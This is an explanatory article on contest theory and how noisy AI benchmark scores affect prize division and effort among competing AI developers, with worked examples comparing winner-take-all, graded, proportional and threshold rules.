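# Dividing rewards among competing AI developers when performance is measured with noise

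## What is shared, who competes, and what noise means

Companies that build AI systems compete for customers, government contracts, prize money and the investment that follows a visible lead. In each case, some rule or market process turns measured performance into a reward, and the measurement is never exact. Economists call such situations contests. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, lists the parts of a contest as a set of competitors, the actions they take before the prize is awarded, the cost of those actions, the prize, and a formula (the contest success function) that links everyone's actions to each competitor's chance of winning.

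Suppose three developers, A, B and C, compete for a $100 million prize for the best coding system. The sponsor sets 100 programming problems. A's system solves 40, B's solves 38 and C's solves 22, so the money should go to A. Before paying, the sponsor runs the same test again, and A solves 37, B solves 39 and C solves 24. B now has the better claim to the prize, although no developer has changed anything between the tests.

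Those figures are invented, but real tests show much the same pattern. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode to 16 AI models and ran every problem five times. At the usual 95 percent level, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, and the top three models were all among the unresolved cases. For every model but one, the range of plausible ranks, also at the 95 percent level, was two to four positions wide.

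### Where the noise comes from

Noise is the part of a measured score that does not come from the developer's effort or ability. In the coding test it has two sources. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The sponsor also had to choose some problems and leave out others, and another choice might have suited B better than A. Zhou and colleagues write the variance of a score, the standard measure of how much it would scatter, as

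variance = (S + W/R) / N

where N is the number of problems, R the number of runs per problem, S the variation in a model's success rate from problem to problem, and W the average randomness from run to run on a single problem. More runs shrink only W/R. More problems shrink everything. On this benchmark W was small next to S, since the models passed about 80 percent of the problems on all five runs or failed them on all five. Even endless repetition would therefore have narrowed the margin of error by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the one most sensitive to re-running.

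How noisy the test is depends on what the sponsor means to reward. If the prize is for solving these 99 problems, the choice of problems is part of the rules, and only randomness between runs can produce a wrong winner. If the prize is for being good at programming, the 99 problems are a sample, and the luck of the sample is also a large source of noise.

Rankings are not close to random. Many leaderboards use one AI model to judge the others' answers, and in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) the same judge repeated its work ten times. Individual verdicts changed, but the model in first place never did, because averaging several hundred verdicts per model removed most of the noise. One pair in the middle of the table swapped places in four of the ten re-runs. The experiment did not measure noise from the choice of test questions, so it gives a lower bound on the total. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions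 2026* (2026), which covers a competition between research teams to detect false statements by image-reading AI models, warns that the order of neighbouring teams is often not robust. Whether noise changes who wins a prize depends mostly on how close the leaders are.

Theorists usually combine all of this into one random term. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models a worker's output as the worker's investment plus luck. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) multiplies effort by luck, so the same bad luck lowers a high-effort competitor's score by more points than a low-effort competitor's. In both papers, the random term can also represent ability that nobody yet knows. For AI tests, it seems better to keep ability separate, because a re-run can reveal bad luck but doesn't change the system's ability.

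### A chance, a share and a market

People say that developers "compete for a share" of AI's rewards when they may mean any of three arrangements.

In a lottery-like contest, one developer gets the whole prize, and effort raises the chance of winning it. Noise can make a contest work this way even when the sponsor intends to reward the best developer. If developer A would come first in 57 of every 100 re-runs, a single winner-take-all run gives A a 57 percent chance of the prize. In a sharing contest, every developer is certain to get a share once the scores are in. Corchón points out that the same formula describes both kinds of contest, since a value of 0.3 can mean a 30 percent chance of the prize or 30 percent of the prize.

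In a market, buyers divide the rewards through their purchases, without a sponsor. Models of AI competition often represent this as a contest. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm's running profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rivals', and the leading example treats those profits as shares of a prize. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories compete for a commercial prize through the dates at which they reach a given level of capability, so arriving early is equivalent to scoring high. Modeling a market as a contest is convenient, but it can miss that the total reward need not be fixed, because better products may draw in new customers (Corchón allows for this by letting the value of the prize depend on effort). It can also miss that a buyer may care about price or an existing contract and never look at a benchmark.

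Does it matter to a developer whether it faces a chance or a share? Suppose B can have a 30 percent chance of the whole 100, or 30 for certain. Over many repetitions the chance would bring in 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. A developer that cares only about this average is risk-neutral, and it will treat the two offers alike. It will also put in the same effort under either, because its expected payoff is the same expression in both cases:

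expected payoff = p × prize − cost of effort

with p read as a chance or as a share.

A risk-averse developer will accept a lower average payment in return for certainty. A common way to model this is to value money at its square root, so that 100 is worth 10. A 30 percent chance of 100 is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, the same as a certain 9. The developer would swap that chance for any sure payment above 9, and would find a certain 30, worth about 5.5, very generous.

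Most of the theory assumes risk neutrality. Lazear and Rosen defend this assumption for firms by arguing that owners can spread their risks over a portfolio. That argument applies fairly well to an investor with money in several AI companies, but it would be harder to apply to a company that goes bankrupt if it loses.

That company cannot offset one loss with later wins, and the portfolio argument does not apply to its staff or founders. People are often risk-averse even over small sums. Cason and colleagues offered 144 undergraduates a series of choices between a sure dollar and a growing chance of three dollars, and more than 60 percent kept taking the sure dollar after the gamble had become worth more on average. These choices are a poor guide to how a company's board views risk.

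### Five ways to divide 100

A division rule maps measured performance to each developer's part of the prize. Five rules cover most of the cases in the literature:

- Winner-take-all gives the whole prize to the top-ranked developer.
- Graded prizes by rank give fixed amounts for first, second and third place.
- Proportional sharing gives each developer a part in proportion to its score.
- An equal split ignores the scores.
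- Payment for passing a threshold rewards every developer that reaches a set standard.

Applied to the two runs of the sponsor's test, with amounts in the order A, B, C, they give the following.

| Division rule | First run (40, 38, 22 solved) | Second run (37, 39, 24 solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| Graded prizes of 60, 30 and 10 | 60, 30, 10 | 30, 60, 10 |
| Proportional sharing | 40, 38, 22 | 37, 39, 24 |
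| Equal split | 33.3 each | 33.3 each |
| Threshold of 30 solved, prize split among those who pass | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 0 |

A's score fell by three problems in the re-run. A therefore loses all 100 under winner-take-all, 30 under the graded prizes and 3 under proportional sharing. It loses nothing under the equal split. It also loses nothing under the threshold, but only because both its scores are well above it. If the sponsor had set the threshold at 38, A would have passed on the first run, failed on the second and lost 50.

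Under both graded prizes and winner-take-all, pay depends on rank rather than on the size of the lead, which Lazear and Rosen treat as the distinguishing feature of a contest. A gets the same for winning by two problems as for winning by twenty. This is crude, but the test only has to put the developers in order. Proportional sharing needs a scale on which "twice as good" has a clear meaning. A count of solved problems may serve as such a scale, but many ratings computed from head-to-head comparisons have no natural zero, so dividing money in proportion to them would be arbitrary.

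A threshold can also work without rivalry. Lazear and Rosen describe a version that pays a worker more for beating a fixed standard than for falling short of it, regardless of how anyone else does. A sponsor who used this version for AI developers could not know the total bill in advance. Splitting a fixed 100 among those who pass, as in the table, caps the bill but brings back the rivalry, since each developer would rather be the only one to pass.

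### Two developers and a prize of 100

Effort means whatever a developer spends to improve its result, such as staff time, money or computing power. Each developer's best level of effort depends on its rivals' effort, so theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

The simplest contest has two risk-neutral developers and a prize of 100. Each wins with a probability equal to its part of the total effort. If A spends x and B spends y, A's expected payoff is

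100 × x / (x + y) − x

One more unit of spending raises A's expected winnings by 100 × y / (x + y)², which is the slope of the first term, and it costs 1. A should go on spending until the two are equal:

100 × y / (x + y)² = 1

B faces the same problem with x and y swapped, so we can set x = y. The left side becomes 100x / 4x², or 25/x, which equals 1 when x = 25. Each developer spends 25, wins half the time, and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 = 25.

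Neither developer gains by changing its spending. If B spends 25, A expects a net gain of 24.98 from spending either 24 or 26, just under the 25 it expects from matching B. A larger change lowers A's expected gain further. If A spends 50, it wins two times in three, but its expected gain is only 66.7 − 50 = 16.7.

Both would be better off if each spent only 10. Each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 40 instead of 25. But this is not an equilibrium, because if one spends 10, the other does best by spending about 21.6, which raises its expected payoff to about 46.8. An agreement to spend less therefore needs some way to keep both from breaking it.

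According to Corchón, when n identical competitors compete for a prize V in this way, each spends (n − 1)V/n². With three developers and a prize of 100, each spends 22.2. That is less than each spends in the two-developer case, but total spending rises from 50 to 66.7, and each developer's expected payoff falls to 11.1.

These theorems describe an assumed contest and depend heavily on its smooth link between effort and odds. If the bigger spender were certain to win, then starting from 25 each, A could spend 26 and take the whole 100, B could answer with 27, and no pair of fixed amounts would be stable. Lazear and Rosen make the same point about tournaments, which have a stable solution of this kind only if chance plays a large enough part. So noise can send the reward to the wrong competitor, and it also changes how hard the competitors find it worthwhile to try.

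### What the sponsor wants

In the two-developer contest the sponsor pays 100 and the developers spend 50 between them. Whether that is a good result for the sponsor depends on what the 50 produces. Corchón separates contests whose effort is wasted, such as lobbying for a monopoly, from contests that produce something useful, such as research. A planner concerned with general welfare would stop many of the wasteful contests and might well subsidise the useful ones. Most prize sponsors want more useful effort. A smaller body of work treats effort as a loss to society. *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* (2024) studies an organiser who wants to pick able people while wasting as little effort as possible, and who may award some prizes by lot.

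AI development does not fit neatly on either side, because the effort that wins the market also produces things people want and may raise a risk that falls on everyone, including the losers and bystanders. In Gan's model, each laboratory keeps the whole advantage of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing firms, whichever was ahead. These are modelling assumptions, and neither paper measures how large the danger is.

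It also matters where the effort goes. Gan divides a laboratory's computing power among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them less likely to cause harm. Chips used for one purpose are not available for the others. Capability effort goes toward making a developer's systems more capable or finishing them sooner, and safety effort goes toward making harm less likely. A prize for the top score on a coding test rewards only capability effort.

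The question is how the division of the prize and the noise in the measurement together change both kinds of effort. A sponsor worried about the shared risk may want a rule that makes developers race less, whereas contest designers usually want competitors to race harder. The obvious approach is to make the rewards more equal. But an equal split removes the reward for everything the test measures, not only for racing. If the test measures safety, developers lose that reason to spend on it.

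## How noisy scores become winning odds

In the two-developer contest with a prize of 100, each developer's chance of winning equalled its share of the total effort. That is only one possible assumption about luck. A developer that puts in twice as much effort as its only rival might win 59 percent of the time or 89 percent, depending on how noisy the scoring is.

Most of the literature uses one of two contest success functions. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the ratio form in 1980. If developer i puts in effort x_i, its chance of beating everyone else is

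p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

With r = 1, this is the part-of-total rule. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that Tullock's formula was only one of two natural families. He proposed a difference form, also known as the logit form:

p_i = e^(k·x_i) / (e^(k·x_1) + e^(k·x_2) + … + e^(k·x_n))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The ratio form depends on the ratio between developers' spending, and the logit form depends on the difference. The exponents r and k set how decisive spending is. When they are zero, every developer has an equal chance of winning. As they grow without limit, the biggest spender's chance of winning approaches 100%.

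The two forms give different results when a developer makes no effort. Under the ratio form, that developer gets nothing if its rival makes any effort at all. If both were at zero, the smallest effort would raise either one's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent, so Hirshleifer concludes that mutual restraint can never be an equilibrium. A modeller who picks the ratio form therefore rules out a peaceful outcome before doing any analysis. Under the logit form, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is 100 and k is 0.04, and two rivals that both make no effort have no reason to start. In another of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more makes an effort of about 66 and wins 93 percent of the time, while its rival makes no effort and still has expected winnings of 6.7.

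### Deriving the ratio form from a noisy ranking

Neither formula includes a test or a score. In *Unifying Contests*, Fu and Lu (2007) linked the formulas to noisy scores by adapting a result that the economist Daniel McFadden had proved about consumers choosing between products. In Fu and Lu's model, each developer receives a noisy score, and the highest score wins.

Let developer i's score be

score_i = ln(x_i) + noise_i

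where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of effort then adds the same 0.69 to the score. The logarithm is there because the noise multiplies output, and multiplying two numbers is the same as adding their logarithms.

Next, suppose each developer's noise comes independently from a Gumbel distribution, which means that

probability that noise_i is below z = exp(−e^(−r·z))

where exp(a) is another way of writing e^a. This distribution is lopsided, with a longer tail of good luck than of bad. Its standard deviation is π/(r√6), or about 1.28/r, so r is the inverse of the noise scale.

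A score below t requires noise below t − ln(x_i). Substituting this into the Gumbel formula gives

probability that score_i is below t = exp(−x_i^r · e^(−r·t))

The last step is easier if we replace each score t with u = e^(−r·t), which turns the highest score into the smallest u. The probability that developer i's value is above u is then exp(−x_i^r · u). This is also the probability that an alarm clock that rings at random, at a constant rate of x_i^r per unit of time, has not rung by time u. The developer with the smallest value wins, so we can treat the contest as a race in which the winner is the developer whose clock rings first.

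If S is the sum of all the rates, the chance that clock i rings first, and does so in a short interval du around time u, is x_i^r · exp(−S·u) · du. Adding this up over all times gives the chance that clock i rings first, x_i^r / S, which is the ratio form.

When two developers exert efforts of 2 and 1, the leader wins with probability 2^r / (2^r + 1), and its lead in the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for every r.

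| r | Standard deviation of the noise | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 59% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 89% |

The part-of-total rule, which is the case r = 1, implies quite a lot of noise. Under it, luck one standard deviation above average makes a developer's measured output 3.6 times what it would be with average luck. At r = 3, the same luck makes it about 1.5 times as large.

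A low r may not mean that the test is noisy. Fu and Lu hold the noise at a fixed scale and let a developer's underlying output depend on effort, for example as x^r. This is equivalent to multiplying every score by r, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A sponsor therefore can't tell from a record of efforts and winners whether r is low because the test is noisy or because extra spending does little for performance. The difference matters because running the test more often will make the contest more decisive only if the test is noisy.

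Replacing ln(x_i) with x_i in the same derivation gives the logit form, in which noise adds to effort instead of multiplying it. Ewerhart and Sun note in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that theorists often assume multiplicative noise, although additive noise may be equally plausible, depending on the application.

### Why Gumbel noise

The Gumbel distribution is partly a mathematical convenience, but it also has a natural interpretation, which Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, call the "best shot". Suppose developers put their effort into independent attempts, and each submits only its best one. A makes 40 attempts, B makes 38 and C makes 22, all equally promising. Each of the 100 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so A wins 40 percent of the time. This is the ratio form with r = 1, and it holds however much the attempts vary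 in quality.

*Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya of where these formulas come from, describes a patent race in which research spending sets each firm's rate of discovery. When firms hardly discount the future, their chances of winning also approach the ratio form. The date of each firm's discovery plays the role of its alarm clock in the derivation.

With two competitors, more than one kind of noise produces the ratio form. For example, multiplying effort by exponentially distributed luck produces it with r = 1, even though the logarithm of that luck has its long tail on the bad side. Jia and colleagues report that with three or more competitors, only one family of independent multiplicative noise produces the ratio form, and its logarithm follows a Gumbel distribution. A noise assumption that gives the ratio form for two developers may therefore not give it when a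 third enters.

### The odds between two developers ignore a third

The other route to these formulas starts from general requirements, or axioms. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms in this way. Vesperoni (2013), in *A contest success function for rankings*, lists the five requirements behind the general result, which in plain words are these:

- The chances are between zero and one, and they sum to one.
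- More effort raises a competitor's own chance and lowers everyone else's.
- Only effort counts, so competitors who swap efforts also swap chances.
- If some competitors drop out, their efforts have no effect on the contest among those who remain.
- The chances in that smaller contest are in the same proportions as before.

The last requirement matters most. Suppose A, B and C put in efforts of 40, 38 and 22 under the ratio form with r = 1. If C drops out, A's chance rises from 40 to 51 percent and B's from 38 to 49. If C instead doubles its effort to 44, A's chance falls to 33 percent and B's to 31. The odds between A and B are 40 to 38 in all three cases. C therefore always takes its winnings from A and B in proportion to their chances, even if it resembles one of them more than the other.

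It takes only a few lines to get from there to a formula. Pick a yardstick competitor that spends 1, and let f(x) be the odds of a competitor spending x against it. Because third parties do not affect odds, we can imagine the yardstick in any contest we like. A's odds against B must then equal f(x_A) / f(x_B). Everyone's chance is proportional to f, and since the chances sum to one,

p_i = f(x_i) / (f(x_1) + f(x_2) + … + f(x_n))

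If we also require that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, f(x) is x^r, which gives the ratio form. If we instead require that adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves the chances unchanged, f(x) is e^(k·x), which gives the logit form. The table sets r = 1 and k = 0.69 so that both forms give the same chances for efforts of 2 and 1.

| Efforts | Leader's chance, ratio form | Leader's chance, logit form |
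|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 and 2 (both doubled) | 67% | 80% |
| 12 and 11 (both raised by 10) | 52% | 67% |

For money, the ratio form seems the safer default. It gives the same odds whether we count in dollars or euros, while k in the logit form has to change with the currency. The logit form also gives a $10 million lead the same effect between two giants as between two start-ups, which seems odd. For scores without a natural zero, the logit form seems the better choice, because only the gap between scores has a meaning. Leaderboards that rate AI models from head-to-head votes use the logit form, and Gan's model applies it to the dates at which laboratories arrive. The two forms agree if a score rises with the logarithm of spending, because a logit in scores is then a ratio form in spending. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives a family of formulas that satisfy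 a mixture of the two requirements, for cases where neither seems right.

The forms also differ on when a little more effort adds most to a developer's chance of winning. Under the logit form, the gain is largest when the developer's effort equals its rival's. Under the ratio form with r = 1, the first unit of effort adds the most and each later unit adds less. With r = 3, Hirshleifer's formula puts the largest gain at 79 percent of the rival's effort.

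In 1998, Clark and Riis dropped the requirement that competitors be treated equally. Their version multiplies each competitor's x^r by a personal weight. If two developers make equal effort and one has twice the other's weight, it wins two times in three. A larger weight could represent a better reputation or a judge's bias.

### Several prizes

The formulas so far give the chance of coming first. A sponsor who offers second and third prizes also needs the chances of coming second and third. The standard method, which Clark and Riis proposed in 1996, draws the winner using the ratio form, removes that competitor, draws second place from the rest using the same formula, and continues until every prize is assigned. Competitors choose their efforts once, before any draw.

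Suppose A, B and C put in efforts of 3, 2 and 1, with r = 1. The chance that they finish in the order A, B, C is

3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3

since A has 3 of the 6 units in the first draw, and B has 2 of the remaining 3 in the second.

Fu and Lu showed that, if the noise is Gumbel, this description gives exactly the right odds for a contest with a single test, after which the sponsor reads off the whole ranking at once. This works because, when an alarm clock rings at a constant rate, the time it has already run doesn't affect how much longer it will take to ring. So when A's clock has rung, the other two are in the same position as if they had just started. Second place is a fresh contest between them, which A's effort no longer affects.

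Many selection procedures eliminate the losers one at a time. When five cities bid for the 2012 Olympics, the voters eliminated Moscow, New York, Madrid and Paris in turn, leaving London. Fu, Lu and Wang (2014), in *"Reverse" nested lottery contests*, model this by drawing the loser first, with chances proportional to 1/x^r, then the next loser, and so on. They trace the model to Gumbel noise flipped so that its long tail is on the side of bad luck, and interpret it as a "worst-shot" contest that judges competitors by their most serious mistake. A test that grades an AI system on its single worst failure would be closer to this model, whereas a coding prize for the best program out of many attempts would be closer to the best-shot version.

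Vesperoni used axioms to derive the probabilities of whole rankings. He considered two competitors, A and B, in adjacent places, with everyone else's place fixed. He required the odds of A finishing just above B, rather than just below, to equal A's odds of beating B in a contest between the two alone. The probability of a ranking is then proportional to the product of f(x_i)^(−rank_i) over all competitors, where rank_i is 1 for first place, 2 for second and so on.

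The three methods agree for two competitors, but working out all six possible orders shows that they differ for three competitors with efforts of 3, 2 and 1. The last column applies the graded prizes of 60, 30 and 10. Each entry lists the values for A, B and C in that order.

| Method | Chance of first place | Chance of last place | Average prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw winners first | 50%, 33%, 17% | 15%, 27%, 58% | 42.0, 34.7, 23.3 |
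| Draw losers first | 53%, 34%, 13% | 18%, 27%, 55% | 42.3, 34.7, 23.0 |
| Vesperoni's formula | 56%, 33%, 10% | 13%, 25%, 63% | 44.4, 35.0, 20.6 |

The weakest developer is more likely to win under best-shot noise, because one lucky attempt is enough, and the strongest is more likely to finish last under worst-shot noise, where a single bad mistake can put it there. The average prizes are close together, particularly for the two lotteries, so the choice between them matters little to a sponsor with graded prizes. It matters more with a single prize, since C's chance of winning ranges from 10 to 17 percent.

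Contests with thousands of entrants and many equal prizes, such as research grants, need a different approach. In *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024), an entrant wins if its noisy performance clears a cutoff, which adjusts until the number of winners matches the budget. The main condition for winning odds to fit this model is that if one set of rivals is harder to beat than another at some level of effort, it is harder to beat at every level. Assuming that performance equals effort plus noise adds further conditions. For example, if all entrants increase their effort by the same amount, their chances of winning must stay the same.

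### Near-identical entries

The derivation requires the noise in different developers' scores to be independent. But AI developers often build on the same published models or train on similar data, and the choice of test questions then tends to help or hurt them together.

Suppose developers A, B and C are equally good, and B and C have adapted the same underlying model. In the extreme case, B and C have exactly the same noise, while A's is independent. The ratio and logit forms give each developer a 1/3 chance of winning. But B and C always get the same score, so there are only two scores to compare, and A wins with probability 1/2. B and C tie for first the other half of the time, and if the sponsor tosses a coin to break the tie, each wins with probability 1/4.

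The formula is further off if C is very slightly better than B. Then C beats B every time, and the true chances of winning are close to 1/2 for A, 1/2 for C and zero for B. The formula still gives each of them about 1/3.

Most real cases will lie somewhere between independent and identical noise. Vesperoni mentions the nested logit, a version of McFadden's model that allows for correlation. For our three developers it gives

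A's chance = 1 / (1 + 2^λ)

where the correlation between B's and C's noise is 1 − λ². With independent noise λ is 1 and A's chance is 1/3. With a correlation of 0.75, λ is 0.5 and A's chance is 41 percent.

A sponsor needs to know where the noise comes from to tell whether a limit on entries per developer is worth enforcing. Suppose A and B are equally good, and B enters its system a second time under another name. According to the formula, B's combined chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But B gains nothing if all the noise comes from the choice of questions and both copies answer the same questions in the same way. If the noise comes from randomness between runs, the second entry is a new draw, and B's chance does rise.

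Noise that affects every developer's score equally does not change the ranking. If a hard set of questions lowers every score by ten points, the same developer still ranks first.

Shared noise also affects whether a market behaves like a lottery or a sharing contest. Suppose thousands of customers each judge the products themselves, with independent errors. If each picks A with probability p, A's share of sales will be very close to p. Now suppose they all buy whichever product tops a single leaderboard. A then has probability p of getting all the sales, and otherwise gets none.

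### Noise of other sizes and shapes

In the usual formulas, everyone's noise is also the same size. Suppose the three developers again have the same typical score and independent noise, but A's scores are erratic while B's and C's are almost perfectly steady. A comes first whenever it scores above its typical level, which is half the time, and B and C share the remaining wins. Adding more steady rivals with the same typical score would leave A's chance of winning near 1/2.

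An erratic method is especially useful to a developer that is behind. Suppose a developer trails its only rival by 2 points, and both have normal (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 1. The trailing developer wins about 8 percent of the time. If it switches to a riskier method with the same average result but a standard deviation of 3, it wins about 26 percent of the time. The formulas cannot show this gain because they treat the contest's decisiveness as fixed, although developers may partly choose it.

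The best-shot explanation has a similar weakness. In *Microfounded Contest Design*, Kirkegaard (2020) considers a competitor whose individual ideas are better than its rivals', not just more numerous. Counting ideas then gives only a lower limit on that competitor's chance of winning.

Lazear and Rosen's tournament model usually goes with normal noise. If the standard deviation of each developer's noise is σ, the chance that A beats B is

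p_A = Φ((x_A − x_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. According to Jia and colleagues, contest theorists use this version less than the ratio form, most likely because Φ has no simple formula.

When two developers are in a close contest, the choice between normal and Gumbel noise hardly matters. With σ = 1 and a lead of 1, A wins 76 percent of the time under normal noise and 78 percent under Gumbel noise with the same standard deviation. The choice matters more to a sponsor who cares about rare upsets. With a lead of 4, B wins 0.2 percent of the time under normal noise and 0.6 percent under Gumbel noise, more than twice as often.

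A third competitor makes a larger difference. Suppose A is still one point ahead of B, and C posts a fixed score three points above B's usual level. Under Gumbel noise, A's odds against B remain 3.6 to 1. Under normal noise, they are 3.2 to 1 without C and about 17 to 1 with it, because B must now beat its usual score by more than three standard deviations to win, which is far rarer than the two A needs. If the noise in AI tests is close to normal, which is a reasonable guess for scores averaged over many questions, the odds between two developers depend on who else enters.

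### Bonuses and handicaps

Sponsors sometimes want to favour a competitor, perhaps a newcomer or a developer with a good safety record. Many theorists model this by changing the ratio form directly. They multiply a competitor's term by a handicap b_i, add a head start d_i, or do both:

p_i = (b_i·x_i^r + d_i) / (sum of the same expression for all competitors)

Kirkegaard objects that this formula has no convincing basis in noisy performance. The sponsor cannot see effort, so it cannot add a bonus to it. It can only adjust the measured performance, which may produce quite different odds.

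The best-shot contest shows how large the gap can be. Suppose A makes no attempts at all but receives a head start equal to the quality of a typical attempt, so that any single attempt by B has a 50 percent chance of beating it. If B makes one attempt, A wins half the time. The formula agrees if we set r = 1, b = 1 and A's head start to 1, since 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If B makes four attempts, A wins only when all four fall short:

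1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16

That is about 6 percent, while the formula gives 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. A model built on the formula would greatly overstate how long a head start can protect a developer that does nothing.

A percentage bonus is easier to handle than a fixed one. If noise multiplies output, as in the derivation above, raising A's measured output by 10 percent adds ln(1.1) to its score. The ratio form still holds, with A's effort counted as 10 percent larger. Adding a fixed number of points to measured output can't be treated as a fixed percentage increase in effort.

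Kirkegaard starts instead from the measured performances and derives the rule that gets the most effort from the competitors. The sponsor calculates how strongly each performance indicates extra effort, multiplies that figure by a factor specific to the competitor, and gives the prize to the competitor with the highest result. In this model, the best contest between two unequal competitors need not give them equal chances of winning, contrary to what the earlier literature found using the adjusted formula.

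## How splitting a prize changes total effort

A sponsor with $100 million can pay it all to the developer who places first or spread it over several places. In the ratio contest, moving any dollar from first place to a lower one reduces developers' effort. Other assumptions about noise, costs or ability can reverse this result. Effort here is a single quantity, not yet split between capability and safety.

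### Three developers, three prizes

Suppose the sponsor pays V1 for first place, V2 for second and V3 for last. B and C each spend x, and A spends y. If the sponsor fills the places by successive draws from the ratio form, A's chances are

first place: y^r / (y^r + 2x^r)

second place: 2x^r / (y^r + 2x^r) × y^r / (y^r + x^r)

and A comes last otherwise. When y equals x, each chance is 1/3. Now let A spend 1 percent more, so that y^r rises by about r percent. In percentage points, A's chances change as follows:

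- First place rises by r × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2r/9.
- Second place rises by only r/18. A reaches the second draw less often, which costs it r/9, but it wins more of the draws it does reach, which adds r/6.
- Last place falls by 5r/18, since the three changes must sum to zero.

The extra spending costs A one percent of x. In equilibrium that cost equals the expected gain in prize money, so

x = (r/3) × (2/3·V1 + 1/6·V2 − 5/6·V3)

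With a single prize and r = 1, the formula gives 2V/9, which matches Corchón's formula for three competitors. With three equal prizes it gives zero, as it should. For the 50/50/0 split it gives 13.9 each, which we can test directly. If B and C each spend 13.9, A expects a net gain of 19.4 from matching them, 18.6 from spending 10 and 18.1 from spending 20.

| Split of 100 (r = 1) | Effort of each developer | Total effort | Expected net gain of each |
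|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 50/50/0 | 13.9 | 41.7 | 19.4 |
| 60/30/10 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 21.1 |
| Equal split | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |

The 60/30/10 split has a larger top prize than 50/50/0 but produces less effort, because it pays the developer that comes last. At r = 1, moving a dollar from first place to second lowers each developer's effort by 17 cents, and moving it from first to last lowers it by 50 cents.

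A second prize reduces effort less when there are more developers. With n developers, r/n replaces r/3, and the weight on the k-th prize is 1 − (1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−k+1)). For ten developers the first two weights are 0.90 and 0.79, so each developer's effort is 8.4 with two prizes of 50, compared with 9 under winner-take-all. A single prize still produces the most effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, credit Schweinzer and Segev (2012) with proving that this is true of multi-prize ratio contests generally.

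The formula fails when the contest is too decisive. With three developers and one prize, each developer's effort reaches 33.3 at r = 1.5, which equals their expected winnings. Above that value of r, a developer would do better to spend nothing, so the three can't all settle on the same fixed amount.

### Proportional sharing

If the sponsor divides the 100 in proportion to effort, A's share is y / (y + 2x), the same as its chance of winning under winner-take-all with r = 1. Risk-neutral developers value a share of the prize the same as an equal chance of winning all of it, so each again spends 22.2.

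This match holds only if shares follow effort exactly. If the sponsor can see only noisy scores, proportional sharing produces less effort. A 1 percent rise in a developer's spending raises its share s by s(1 − s) percentage points, so each developer spends 100 times the average of s(1 − s). With two developers and exact measurement, s is 1/2 and each spends 25. If luck multiplies their output, with the Gumbel noise that produces r = 1, each developer's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of s(1 − s) is then 1/6, and each spends 16.7. Under winner-take-all with the same noisy test, each still spends 25.

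### The shape of the noise

The case for a single prize depends partly on Gumbel noise. Drugov and Ryvkin asked which split gets the most effort when the noise can have almost any shape. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The developers are identical and risk-neutral, and independent noise adds to their effort.
- Each further unit of effort costs more than the one before.
- The sponsor has a fixed budget, cannot fine anyone, and never pays a lower rank more than a higher one.
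- The noise is spread out enough for a symmetric equilibrium to exist.

The prize split that produces the most total effort depends on the failure rate of the noise. In engineering, the failure rate is the chance that a machine breaks down now, given that it has lasted this long. For noise, it is the density at a given level divided by the probability of exceeding that level. If the failure rate rises with the level, as it does for normal noise, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort. If it falls throughout, as it does for power-law noise, the best split is equal prizes for everyone except the developer in last place. If it neither rises throughout nor falls throughout, the best split is equal prizes for some number of top developers and nothing for the rest.

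When identical developers make equal efforts, noise alone determines their ranking, and a little more effort raises a developer's rank only if a rival's score is just ahead. The leaders' scores are fairly close together when the noise is light-tailed, but when it is heavy-tailed, the winner is often too far ahead for a rival to have caught it with slightly more effort. Even then, the scores in the lower places are close.

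Exponential noise, which has a constant failure rate, is the boundary case in which splitting the prize doesn't change total effort. With three developers and a mean of 1, the average gap between first and second is 1, and the average gap between second and third is 1/2. A little extra effort is therefore twice as likely to lift a developer out of last place as into first. But rewarding everyone who avoids last place splits the prize between two developers, so each gets half as much and the two effects cancel.

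The next table applies Drugov and Ryvkin's equilibrium condition to three developers whose costs rise with the square of effort. It shows effort as a percentage of the effort under a winner-take-all prize.

| Noise added to effort | 50/50/0 | 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, uniform or any other symmetric noise | 50% | 50% |
| Gumbel | 63% | 55% |
| Exponential | 100% | 70% |
| Power law (chance of exceeding z falls as 1/z²) | 125% | 80% |

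When the noise is symmetric and there are at most four competitors, a single prize produces the most total effort, however heavy the tails are. In the table's last row, heavy tails favour a second prize only because the noise is asymmetric, allowing extreme good luck but not extreme bad luck.

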